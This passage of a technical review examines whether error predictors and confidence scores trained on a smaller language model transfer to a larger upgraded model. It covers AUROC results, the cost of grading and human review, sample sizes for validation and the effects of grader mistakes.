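| Questions and answers from Stack Exchange forums | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Code | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The small model's entropy alone scored only 0.54 on Wikipedia, so the probes used something other than its overall uncertainty. But the gap between the two classes made the task easier. When Ahdritz and colleagues removed it, accuracy for the 7B and 65B pair fell from 85% to about 75%.

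Another method uses no labels from the larger model. It puts one of the small model's own guesses into the prompt as a hint and measures whether the model becomes more certain. This method scored 0.68 to 0.71 for LLaMA 7B but did no better than chance for Pythia, another model family.

This ability could reduce false alarms after an upgrade. A frozen predictor gives low confidence to questions that only the small model gets wrong, and a probe like this one might pick out the questions where the larger model knows what the small one doesn't. The labels are also easy to produce, because they only require running the larger model on existing text. But they measure the larger model's certainty rather than its correctness, so a probe trained on them would give high scores to the larger model's confident mistakes, which are the ones an operator most needs to catch.

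### How many answers could the operator release?

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) tested question-only predictors on a much broader set of models. It combined four ways of turning a question into numbers with three classifiers, and trained each combination separately on the graded answers of each of 41 language models, giving 492 model-predictor pairs. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

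Most pairs did little better than chance, and only a few had an AUROC near 0.7. The researchers also trained small language models as predictors, which Zhou and colleagues had suggested as a next step, but these weren't competitive with the simpler classifiers.

The benchmark's main measure is the largest share of questions a system can answer while keeping its accuracy above a chosen level. This share was fairly large at 80% accuracy, because the best model was right on 75% of questions without any filter. It fell sharply at 90% and 95%, and above 95% it was close to zero for every predictor.

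A short calculation shows why. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time and the predictor's scores for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread. The operator could then release the following shares of answers:

| Accuracy wanted among released answers | Predictor with AUROC 0.70 | Predictor with AUROC 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 92% |
| 90% | 24% | 67% |
| 95% | 3% | 42% |

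The best of these question-only predictors reached an AUROC of about 0.70, while text predictors that also use the answer typically reach 0.85. Under a strict standard, the question-only predictors would leave nearly all the work to reviewers, even though they were trained on the right model's labels.

When Pacchiardi and colleagues took predictors trained on MMLU-Pro and tested them on BIG-Bench Hard, the shares were even lower. The best pairs on MMLU-Pro weren't the best on BIG-Bench Hard, so an operator can't assume that the best pair on one benchmark will suit the service's own questions.

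### A hundred graded answers from the new model

Between using no labels from the larger model and using thousands, there is a middle course. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, combined a few of the new model's results with many results from older models:

1. Collect graded answers from several older models on the same large set of questions.
2. Choose about 100 of these as reference questions, and describe each model by its right and wrong answers to them.
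3. Train one predictor on all the older models. Its inputs are a question's embedding, or its similarity to the reference questions, plus the answering model's 100 marks.
4. Give the new model the 100 reference questions, grade its answers, and use those marks as the description of the new model.

A made-up example shows what the 100 marks can add. Suppose the small model gets 80% of date questions and 40% of arithmetic questions right, while the large model gets 85% and 95%. A predictor that learned only the small model's accuracy on each topic would rank dates above arithmetic. With equally many questions on each topic, its AUROC on the large model would be 0.36, which is worse than guessing, while the opposite ranking would give 0.64. If the reference set has 50 questions on each topic, the large model will make more mistakes on dates than on arithmetic more than 90% of the time, so a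 small sample is usually enough to reveal the reversal.

The predictor has to combine the marks with the question to benefit from them. One model's marks are the same for every new question, so adding them to a weighted sum would raise or lower all its scores by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. The versions that Pacchiardi and colleagues selected all avoided this, either by using decision trees or by multiplying each mark by the new question's similarity to the reference question it was given for.

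One of their two tests resembles an upgrade. They trained on eight older OpenAI models, from text-ada-001 to versions of GPT-3.5, and tested on four versions of GPT-4. The questions came from 22 reasoning datasets. They compared four predictors on the same target models and questions:

| Predictor | Graded answers from the new model | Results from older models |
|---|---|---|
| Fully target-trained | about 26,000 | No |
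| Reference marks plus older models | 100 | Yes |
| Reference answers only | 100 | No |
| Older models only | None | Yes |

The last row is strict transfer. The second test had the same design but used 30 models from several developers and about 4,300 questions.

When the new questions were of the same kind as the training questions, the predictor trained fully on the target model was always the best, but its lead over the predictor given 100 marked answers was generally small. The predictor given 100 marked answers almost always did as well as or better than predictors that used only the older models' results or only the 100 marked answers. Choosing the reference questions at random worked about as well as more elaborate methods, and using more than about 100 improved the results little.

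No method was clearly best on new kinds of question. In four of the seven tests, strict transfer or training on the 100 answers alone beat the combined method, though all the predictors usually scored poorly in those four. Even the target-trained predictor sometimes did badly, so labels from the target model are little help when they come from a different kind of question.

*From the Zoo to the BULLPEN* (2026) takes the same approach further, with 260 open models and a pool of 24,118 questions. In addition to each model's marks, it uses the text of the model's answers and a summary of the questions on which the model does unusually well. The summary weights each question by the model's mark minus the share of all models that got it right, so a right answer counts for 0.1 if 90% of models got the question right and 0.9 if only 10% did. Subtracting this share removes the difficulty common to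 all models and leaves the model's own strengths and weaknesses, which an old predictor gets wrong.

### The small model's own confidence

An operator could also skip the training. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, took the answer from a strong model and the confidence from a weaker one. GPT-4 didn't reveal its token probabilities at the time, so they gave the same multiple-choice question to Llama 2 70B and used the probability that Llama assigned to its own answer, even if GPT-4 chose a different one. The method needs no graded answers from either model, but it works only if the same questions are hard for both models.

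The test covered 12 question sets, with up to 250 questions from each. The "stated confidence" in the table is the number the target model gave when asked how sure it was.

| Target model | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, Llama 2's confidence | AUROC, both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58.1% | 0.514 | 0.708 | 0.709 |
| Claude-v1.3 | 65.5% | 0.637 | 0.671 | 0.687 |
| GPT-4 | 73.5% | 0.646 | 0.657 | 0.699 |

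The gain from using Llama 2 70B's confidence shrinks from 0.194 to 0.011 as the target model gets stronger. Llama 2 70B answered 58.8% of the questions correctly, about as many as GPT-3.5 and far fewer than GPT-4.

In the paper's headline result for GPT-4, replacing the model's stated confidence with confidence borrowed from the smaller model raised "AUC" from 80.5% to 82.1%. "AUC" here means the model's average accuracy over every possible share of questions answered, not AUROC, and random confidence would score 73.5%. By this measure, borrowed confidence beat stated confidence on 9 of the 12 question sets. It did clearly worse on TruthfulQA, with an AUROC of about 0.54 against 0.665.

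Combining the two scores worked better because stated confidence is coarse. GPT-4 gave only eight different values, and gave 0.9 for half of the questions. Adding 0.1% of Llama's probability, enough to break ties, raised the AUROC to 0.692. An operator whose larger model is open has less to gain, since that model's own token probabilities aren't coarse. Llama 2 70B's probabilities had an AUROC of 0.738 on its own answers, compared with 0.548 for its stated confidence.

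Shrivastava and colleagues found that a model tended to be a better substitute for the target model if both got the same questions right. The correlation with GPT-4's right and wrong answers was 0.39 for Llama 2 70B and 0.19 for Llama 2 13B.

Later methods also give the second model the target's answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) scores each token of the answer by the second model's surprise and entropy at that point. Suppose the target answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, and the second model gives that word a probability of 5%. The surprise is 4.3 bits. If the second model gives "Canberra" 90%, its entropy is low, and the high surprise is a strong hint that the target is wrong. If it spreads its probability evenly over twenty cities, including Sydney, its entropy is also 4.3 bits, and the same surprise reflects the second model's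 own uncertainty. In the paper's experiments, surprise was most useful when the target was confidently wrong, and entropy was most useful for questions that depend on retrieved information. A small second model would also show high surprise at correct answers that only the larger model has learned.

Other researchers have applied the idea to agents, models that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) proposes checking an agent's tool calls with a second model's token probabilities, without training. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) used Qwen-3.8 27B to score agents' actions this way, but every version of the method was poor at separating right from wrong. Multiplying the token probabilities was nearly useless because the product was always close to zero for long actions, and no way of correcting for length was consistently the best. For many closed models,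 the second model also had to work without the agent's hidden reasoning, which may explain part of the failure.

### What the larger model's labels add

The GPT-4 comparison is the most relevant test of target labels against strict transfer, because it used the same targets, questions and inputs for both, and the older models were weaker models from the same developer. Training on the target's labels improved the ranking on familiar kinds of question. However, Pacchiardi and colleagues show the differences only in a chart, without exact figures, and their strict transfer pooled eight older models, some of them very weak. They also didn't use a small language model as the reader, because the embeddings came from a separate OpenAI model. An operator with one 8-billion-parameter model would need to train the same reader twice, once on that model's labels and once on its larger sibling's, and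 test both versions on the sibling, which none of the comparisons here does.

Labels marking the larger model's mistakes seem to add less when the predictor can check the answer. The text predictors by Xiao and colleagues and by Rathmayr and colleagues performed almost as well without them. A predictor that sees only the question depends much more on information about which model will answer.

Training on the larger model's labels corrects the harmful cases, in which the small model was right and the larger one is wrong, because those questions now count as errors. But the question may contain no sign that the larger model will get it wrong, and better labels can't supply that information. Where two models disagreed, Ashuach and colleagues' question-only probes did little better than chance, even when trained on the target model's labels.

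An operator who has paid for labels from the larger model should usually give the predictor that model's answer as well as the question. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, adding the full response improved the ranking on MMLU. The gain was far larger than the difference Pacchiardi and colleagues found between using 100 target labels and using 26,000, which they called "generally small". A predictor that sees only the question makes sense mainly when the larger model is expensive to run and the operator wants to avoid calls that are likely to fail.

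## What does transfer save once the cost of checking it is counted?

The saving from transfer depends on who would otherwise grade the larger model's answers and how much extra review a weaker predictor causes. The operator also has to grade some of those answers to check whether the old predictor works on them, which reduces the saving.

### The price of a new predictor

A predictor trained on the larger model takes resources at five stages: generating answers, grading them, recording activations, training the predictor, and running it on every answer the service gives.

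Recording activations and training and running the predictor take very little time or storage. When Dardini and Calegari recorded Qwen3-8B's activations, generation took about 7 milliseconds per prompt with or without recording. Their predictor stores 96 KiB per answer, so 1,000 answers take less than 100 MB. Training took under 20 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), and scoring 100,000 answers would take 2.4 seconds. Hosting the model, which recording requires, can be cheap. SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost for a large cloud company at $0.07 to $0.14 per million tokens on Nvidia's B200 chips, depending on speed.

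DigitalOcean's *Inference Pricing*, a cloud provider's price list last checked on 1 December 2026, includes both DeepSeek models from the medical exam comparison. V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens, and V4 Pro costs $1.32 and $3.96. If each question has 300 tokens and each answer 500, generating a thousand answers costs $0.18 with V4 Flash and $2.38 with V4 Pro.

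Suppose Claude Opus 5.5 grades each answer by comparing it with a reference answer, reading 1,000 tokens and writing 100. At $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, grading a thousand answers costs $6, or as little as $3 with the batch discount. A string comparison would cost practically nothing. Expert rates vary widely, but at an assumed $60 an hour and three minutes per answer, expert grading would cost $3 per answer, or $3,000 per thousand.

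| Cost for 1,000 answers | Automatic grading | Expert grading |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the answers with V4 Pro | $2.38 | $2.38 |
| Grading | $6.00 | $3,000.00 |
| Recording activations | about $0 | about $0 |
| Training (20 minutes on an H100 GPU at $4.41 an hour) | $1.47 | $1.47 |
| Total | $9.85 | $3,003.85 |

If the small model's grades already exist, transfer removes everything in the table, but not the cost of running the predictor. If the predictor uses the small model to read text, that model also has to stay in service after the upgrade. At V4 Flash's input price, reading 100,000 questions and answers would cost about $11.

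If the small model's answers haven't already been graded, transfer saves almost nothing. Grading a thousand answers takes as long whichever model wrote them, so the operator would save only the $2.20 difference in generation cost. Even that saving disappears once the larger model is in service, because it is then producing answers that can be graded anyway. Transfer makes sense when the small model's grades already exist or are easier to get than the larger model's, for example because customers have reported the small model's mistakes over the years.

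Nguyen (2026), in *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, reports that training a predictor on 1,000 automatically graded answers took about $25 and two hours per model. That is more than in the table but trivial compared with expert grading.

A smaller model isn't always cheaper to run. Maxim AI's *qwen3-8b Cost Calculator* lists Qwen3-8B at $0.117 per million input tokens and $0.455 per million output tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter, while Maxim AI's *qwen3-32b Cost Calculator* lists the larger Qwen3-32B at $0.08 and $0.28.

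### What falling prices do to the saving

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026) add in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches the score, at 75-fold a year, and that the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a lower rate of 5- to 10-fold a year. At 13-fold, the $9.85 in the table would fall to $0.76 within a year, while the experts would still cost $3,000.

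But the 13-fold figure describes buyers who switch to whichever model reaches the same score most cheaply, and the operator wants to predict the errors of one particular model. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the posted price of the same model fell by only about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026. For the operator's own pair of sizes, Groq's *On-demand Pricing for Tokens-as-a-Service* listed Llama 3.1 8B at $0.05 and $0.08 per million tokens and Llama 3.3 70B at $0.59 and $0.79 in January 2025, and tokenmark's *Groq API pricing* shows the same four prices in May 2026.

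Zhu also found that the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models use more tokens. If V4 Pro reasoned for 5,000 tokens before each answer, a thousand answers would cost $22 instead of $2.38.

The cost of automatic grading may fall quickly, since the operator is free to change graders, while the cost of generating the target's answers hardly changes. Neither cost was ever a good reason to transfer a predictor. The same is true of other computing costs. Even the 3.7-hour search that σTransfer cut to 40 seconds would cost only about $16 at the H100 price. Expert time is the only large cost, and it would also disappear if an automatic grader became good enough to replace the experts.

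### What a weaker ranking costs

The extra work that a worse predictor causes counts against this saving. GURI, the predictor that uses token probabilities and identities, had an average AUROC of 0.72 when transferred from Llama-3.2-3B to Gemma-4-12B. A version trained on Gemma had an average of 0.82, so the transfer loss was 0.10.

Suppose that the service gets 100,000 questions, that the larger model answers 85% of them correctly, and that the operator accepts a 5% error rate among the released answers. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, the gap between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

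d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With a threshold t, measured from the average score of the wrong answers, the service releases

- a share 1 − Φ(t − d) of the right answers, and
- a share 1 − Φ(t) of the wrong ones.

The operator raises the threshold t until wrong answers make up 5% of what the service releases. For an AUROC of 0.82, d is 1.29 and t is 0.83. About 68% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones then pass, so the service releases 57,570 right answers and 3,030 wrong ones.

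| AUROC | Released | Sent for review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 60,600 | 39,400 |
| 0.78 | 48,400 | 51,600 |
| 0.75 | 38,100 | 61,900 |
| 0.72 | 27,200 | 72,800 |

The transfer loss of 0.10 adds 33,400 reviews. In this range, every 0.01 of AUROC costs the operator another 3,000 to 3,600.

Real scores aren't exactly normally distributed, but Dardini and Calegari's results can be used to test the approximation. On their trivia questions, with half the answers right and a 5% error rate, it predicts that the service could release 18.8% of answers with their own predictor (18.3% measured), 12.7% with the rival ACT-ViT (14.3% measured) and 10.0% with token entropy (6.2% measured). The approximation is good for the trained predictors but overestimates the share for token entropy, apparently because wrong answers get its highest confidence scores more often than its AUROC suggests.

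At $3 each, 33,400 reviews cost about $100,000, far more than the $3,004 the operator saved. If the service sends doubtful answers to Claude Opus 5.5 instead of a person, each review costs 1.1 cents and the total is $374. The table below gives the number of questions at which the extra reviews cost as much as the operator saved.

| | Doubtful answers go to a person | Doubtful answers go to a second model |
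|---|---|---|
| Automatic grading would have cost $9.85 | about 10 | about 2,600 |
| Expert grading would have cost $3,004 | about 3,000 | about 800,000 |

Only the bottom right cell leaves much room for transfer. The calculation assumes that 1,000 grades are enough to train the better predictor, which was roughly true of Kapoor and colleagues' LoRA predictors. ActMap needed about 9,500 grades to beat every label-free score. At $3 each, they would cost $28,500, and the number of questions in the bottom left cell would rise to about 28,000.

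A second model also makes mistakes, and a weak ranking sends it many of the wrong questions. Nguyen tested this by sending Claude Sonnet 4.5 the questions on which three small models had the lowest token probabilities. On MMLU-Pro, the small models averaged 35.8% accuracy and Claude scored 78.7%. Sending Claude 20% of the questions raised accuracy to 45.3%, but a random 20% would have raised it to 44.4%. At 80%, the advantage over random choice was only 4 percentage points. The token-probability scores had an average AUROC of 0.68, not far below that of many transferred predictors.

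### What 200 graded answers can show

The operator won't know in advance whether the transferred predictor has an AUROC of 0.82, 0.72 or 0.52 on the larger model. Suppose experts grade 200 randomly chosen answers from the larger model, for $600, and find 170 right and 30 wrong. The transferred predictor has an AUROC of 0.75 on these answers.

A formula by Hanley and McNeil estimates how far such a figure typically lies from the true one. With A for the AUROC, R for the number of right answers and W for the number of wrong ones,

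SE² = [ A(1 − A) + (R − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (W − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (R · W),

Q₁ = A / (2 − A), Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

Q₁ approximates the chance that two random right answers both score higher than one random wrong answer, and Q₂ the chance that one random right answer scores higher than two random wrong ones. Q₁ is 0.600 and Q₂ is 0.643, which gives a standard error of 0.042. The formula assumes the scores follow a distribution with a particular shape, and swapping the roles of right and wrong answers changes the standard error to 0.054. A reasonable value between the two is 0.045, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.66 to 0.84.

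Two hundred grades are enough to rule out a collapse. ActMap scored 0.520 after its move from 8 to 32 billion parameters, which is five standard errors below 0.75, so a sample of that size would have revealed the failure. But 200 grades are too few to distinguish a good transfer from a poor one. Under the same assumptions as before, the operator could release 8% of answers with a predictor at the bottom of the interval and 66% with one at the top.

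Testing both predictors on the same 200 answers makes the comparison somewhat more precise, because an unusual sample shifts both scores in the same direction. If the two AUROCs have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of their difference is about 0.045, the same as for each AUROC alone, so the operator can be confident only about differences of at least 0.09. Many of the reported losses and gains are smaller than that. The losses of 0.061 to 0.127 for Chuang and colleagues' attention detector would be borderline.

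Grading more answers narrows the interval slowly. With 800 graded answers, 120 of them wrong, the standard error is still 0.021 to 0.027. The operator would need about 1,300 graded answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.05 over a label-free score. Nguyen's results are in line with this. On 931 answers from Qwen-2.5-7B, one score beat another by 0.049, with a 95% interval from 0.008 to 0.087.

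Confirming a modest gain from transfer takes more graded answers from the larger model than the thousand or so that can train a new LoRA predictor. This undermines much of the case for transfer, because an operator with enough graded answers for the check could use them to train a new predictor instead.

The 200 answers are enough to estimate the larger model's accuracy (about 85%, give or take 5 points) and to fit an offset to the old probabilities. They give a less precise estimate of the error rate among released answers. With an AUROC of 0.75, the service would release about 76 of the 200, and about 4 of those would be wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 1% to 13%. To be 95% sure that it is below 5%, the operator would have to grade 59 released answers without finding a mistake.

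An operator can estimate AUROC from equal numbers of right and wrong answers if each group is sampled randomly. This helps because wrong answers are scarce and the standard error depends mostly on them, although finding 100 wrong answers would still mean grading about 670. The releasable share, however, depends heavily on the model's natural accuracy. At an AUROC of 0.82 and a 5% error rate, the service could release 61% of answers when the model is right 85% of the time, but only 6% when it is right half the time. At the models' natural accuracies of 53% to 66%, Dardini and Calegari's predictor could release between 18% and 38% of the trivia answers, depending on the model.

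### Scores that cost nothing

Token probabilities can be used instead of a transferred predictor and require no labels. Nguyen compared them with trained predictors for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The token-probability score was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Each model's trained predictor was a logistic regression on an embedding of the question, fitted to 1,000 of that model's graded answers.

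| AUROC on MMLU-Pro | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability, no labels | 0.714 | 0.650 | 0.678 |
| Question predictor, 1,000 labels | 0.664 | 0.662 | 0.676 |

The label-free score was clearly better for Qwen and about equal for the other two. On TriviaQA, it averaged 0.782, while the predictors trained on MMLU-Pro fell to 0.546.

Nguyen also moved the predictor trained on Qwen's labels to Llama and Mistral, where it scored 0.663 to 0.675, practically the same as the predictors trained on those models' own labels. The transfer loss was therefore about zero, but so was the transfer gain, because the predictor had learned little that the token probabilities didn't already provide.

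With 100 labels, the trained predictor for Llama reached 0.692, above the label-free 0.650, contrary to the abstract's claim that the trained predictor never exceeds the label-free score. This is probably luck, because the scores vary widely with small training sets (25 labels gave anything from 0.484 to 0.757). A more important limitation is that Nguyen's predictors take only the question as input. Predictors that also use the answer or the activations have beaten token probabilities by wide margins, as in Obeso and colleagues' experiments with long factual texts.

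Token probabilities can also fail. Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. In 32 of 35 combinations of models and question sets, the average token entropy was below 0.01 bits, whether the answers were right or wrong. These models wrote a letter or a "yes" with almost complete certainty. (Mudgal reports averages and not AUROCs, and tiny differences in entropy could still rank the answers.)

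Semantic entropy, which compares several sampled answers, did better. In one case, a model wrote "D" with a token entropy of zero, but five samples produced four different letters. Semantic entropy still missed mistakes that a model repeats in every sample, as Gemma3-1B did. It also costs money, about $1,200 to sample five extra answers from V4 Pro for each of 100,000 questions. Each of Mudgal's tests used only 20 to 50 questions, and the models were far smaller than any likely upgrade. The result is therefore mainly a reason to test the free score before relying on it.

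A second baseline uses nothing but the wording. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against a floor, the score that a simple description of the input already achieves. For text, the description is a count of n-grams, which are short runs of letters or words. The two-letter runs in "Paris", for example, are "Pa", "ar", "ri" and "is". A classifier learns from these counts with the same labels and the same split into training and test examples as the probe. The useful figure is then

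share of headroom = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the ceiling is the best score possible, or 1 if nobody knows it.

Garg computed floors for several well-known studies of language models. On two sets of statements about which of two numbers is larger, an n-gram classifier using only the wording predicted whether a statement was true with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so a similar probe score on those sets shows very little. But the same classifier, trained on those statements and tested on Spanish–English translations, had an accuracy of 0.49, no better than chance, while the published probes scored 0.97.

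Changing the model doesn't weaken the questions' wording as a predictor in this way, because the questions stay the same. The operator can therefore train an n-gram classifier on the small model's old grades and test it on the 200 new ones. If the classifier does as well as the transferred probe, the operator has no reason to record or match activations.

Accounting for the floor also changes how earlier results compare. The probe in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* had an AUROC of 0.83 on competition mathematics and about 0.77 on simpler word problems. Using AUROC in the formula, with word counts as the floor and 1 as the ceiling, the probe recovered 29% of the headroom on competition mathematics and 48% on the word problems, which makes the lower score more impressive.

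### Mistakes in the grading

All of these checks depend on correct grades. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of the 61 that used automatic graders, only 14 (23%) compared them with human graders.

They then had people grade the answers of four models to 300 trivia questions and checked how the AUROCs of seven confidence scores changed under automatic graders. Even with good graders, the AUROC of the best score changed by between −0.11 and +0.05. The confidence that Llama-3.1-8B stated in words, for instance, had an AUROC of 0.92 with human grades but averaged 0.81 with good automatic ones. Poor graders lowered the best score by as much as 0.37 and raised the worst by as much as 0.31. Each comparison used only about 100 answers, so the individual figures are rough, but the best scores fell most under poor and middling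 graders too.

A small calculation shows why good predictors lose more, and why the problem grows with a better target model. Suppose that a grader marks 5% of the 170 right answers as wrong and 5% of the 30 wrong ones as right, at random. The pile marked "wrong" then holds 28.5 answers that are really wrong and 8.5 that are right, so 23% of it is mislabelled. In the pile marked "right", the share is under 1%. The distance of the measured AUROC from 0.5 shrinks by a constant factor:

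measured AUROC − 0.5 = (0.991 + 0.770 − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5) = 0.76 × (true AUROC − 0.5).

Grading errors make a predictor with a true AUROC of 0.82 appear to have 0.74, and one with 0.72 appear to have 0.67, so the transfer loss looks like 0.08 instead of 0.10. If half the answers were wrong, the same grader would multiply the AUROC's distance from 0.5 by 0.90. An upgrade that leaves fewer wrong answers can therefore make the predictor look worse, even if neither the grader nor the predictor has changed.

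Real graders don't err at random, so the operator can't just divide by 0.76. Ilia and Aziz found that graders of nearly equal quality could produce different rankings of the confidence scores, depending on whether their mistakes fell on answers with high or low confidence. They recommend comparing the AUROC under automatic grades with the AUROC under human grades, rather than only counting how often the grader agrees with people. About 100 human-graded answers were enough to tell good graders from bad ones. Nguyen also found that two Claude models grading the same 100 answers disagreed on 13 of them.

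### When to transfer and when to grade

The operator can use the larger model's own probabilities, the transferred predictor or a new one trained on the larger model. Any of these needs a few hundred random graded answers to set the threshold, so that cost cancels out. Write N for the number of questions before the next upgrade, c for the cost of one review, G for the cost of grading a training set, and s for the share of answers that a score lets the service release. The costs that differ are

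- own probabilities: N · c · (1 − s_own)
- transferred predictor: N · c · (1 − s_transferred)
- target-trained predictor: N · c · (1 − s_target) + G.

Transfer is the cheapest option only if s_transferred > s_own and N · c · (s_target − s_transferred) < G. This means the old predictor must beat the free score, and the service must be too small, or its reviews too cheap, to recover the cost of grading.

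When reference answers exist, the second condition almost never holds. The operator should grade a thousand or more of the larger model's answers automatically, have people check about 100 of the grades, and train a new predictor for roughly the price of a lunch.

Where only experts can grade, the choice depends on what the old predictor takes as input. Unmatched activations aren't worth trying on a new model. A text predictor is a reasonable stopgap, since the losses in that group were mostly small and the lead over token probabilities was sometimes large. For anything in between, 200 graded answers will often fail to show a difference from the token probabilities. The operator should then use the token probabilities, which need no second model and don't depend on old grades. (If a closed provider hides them, a strong model with a prompt can judge the answers instead.)

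The stopgap needn't last long, because reviewers produce new grades as they work. In the example above, with an AUROC of 0.72, the service sends 73% of answers to reviewers, so they will have graded 1,000 of the larger model's answers after about 1,400 questions. As with the offset, the operator should also have a random sample of the released answers graded, and give each of these more weight in training, in inverse proportion to the share of released answers that are checked. The new predictor then adds little expense beyond grading that sample.
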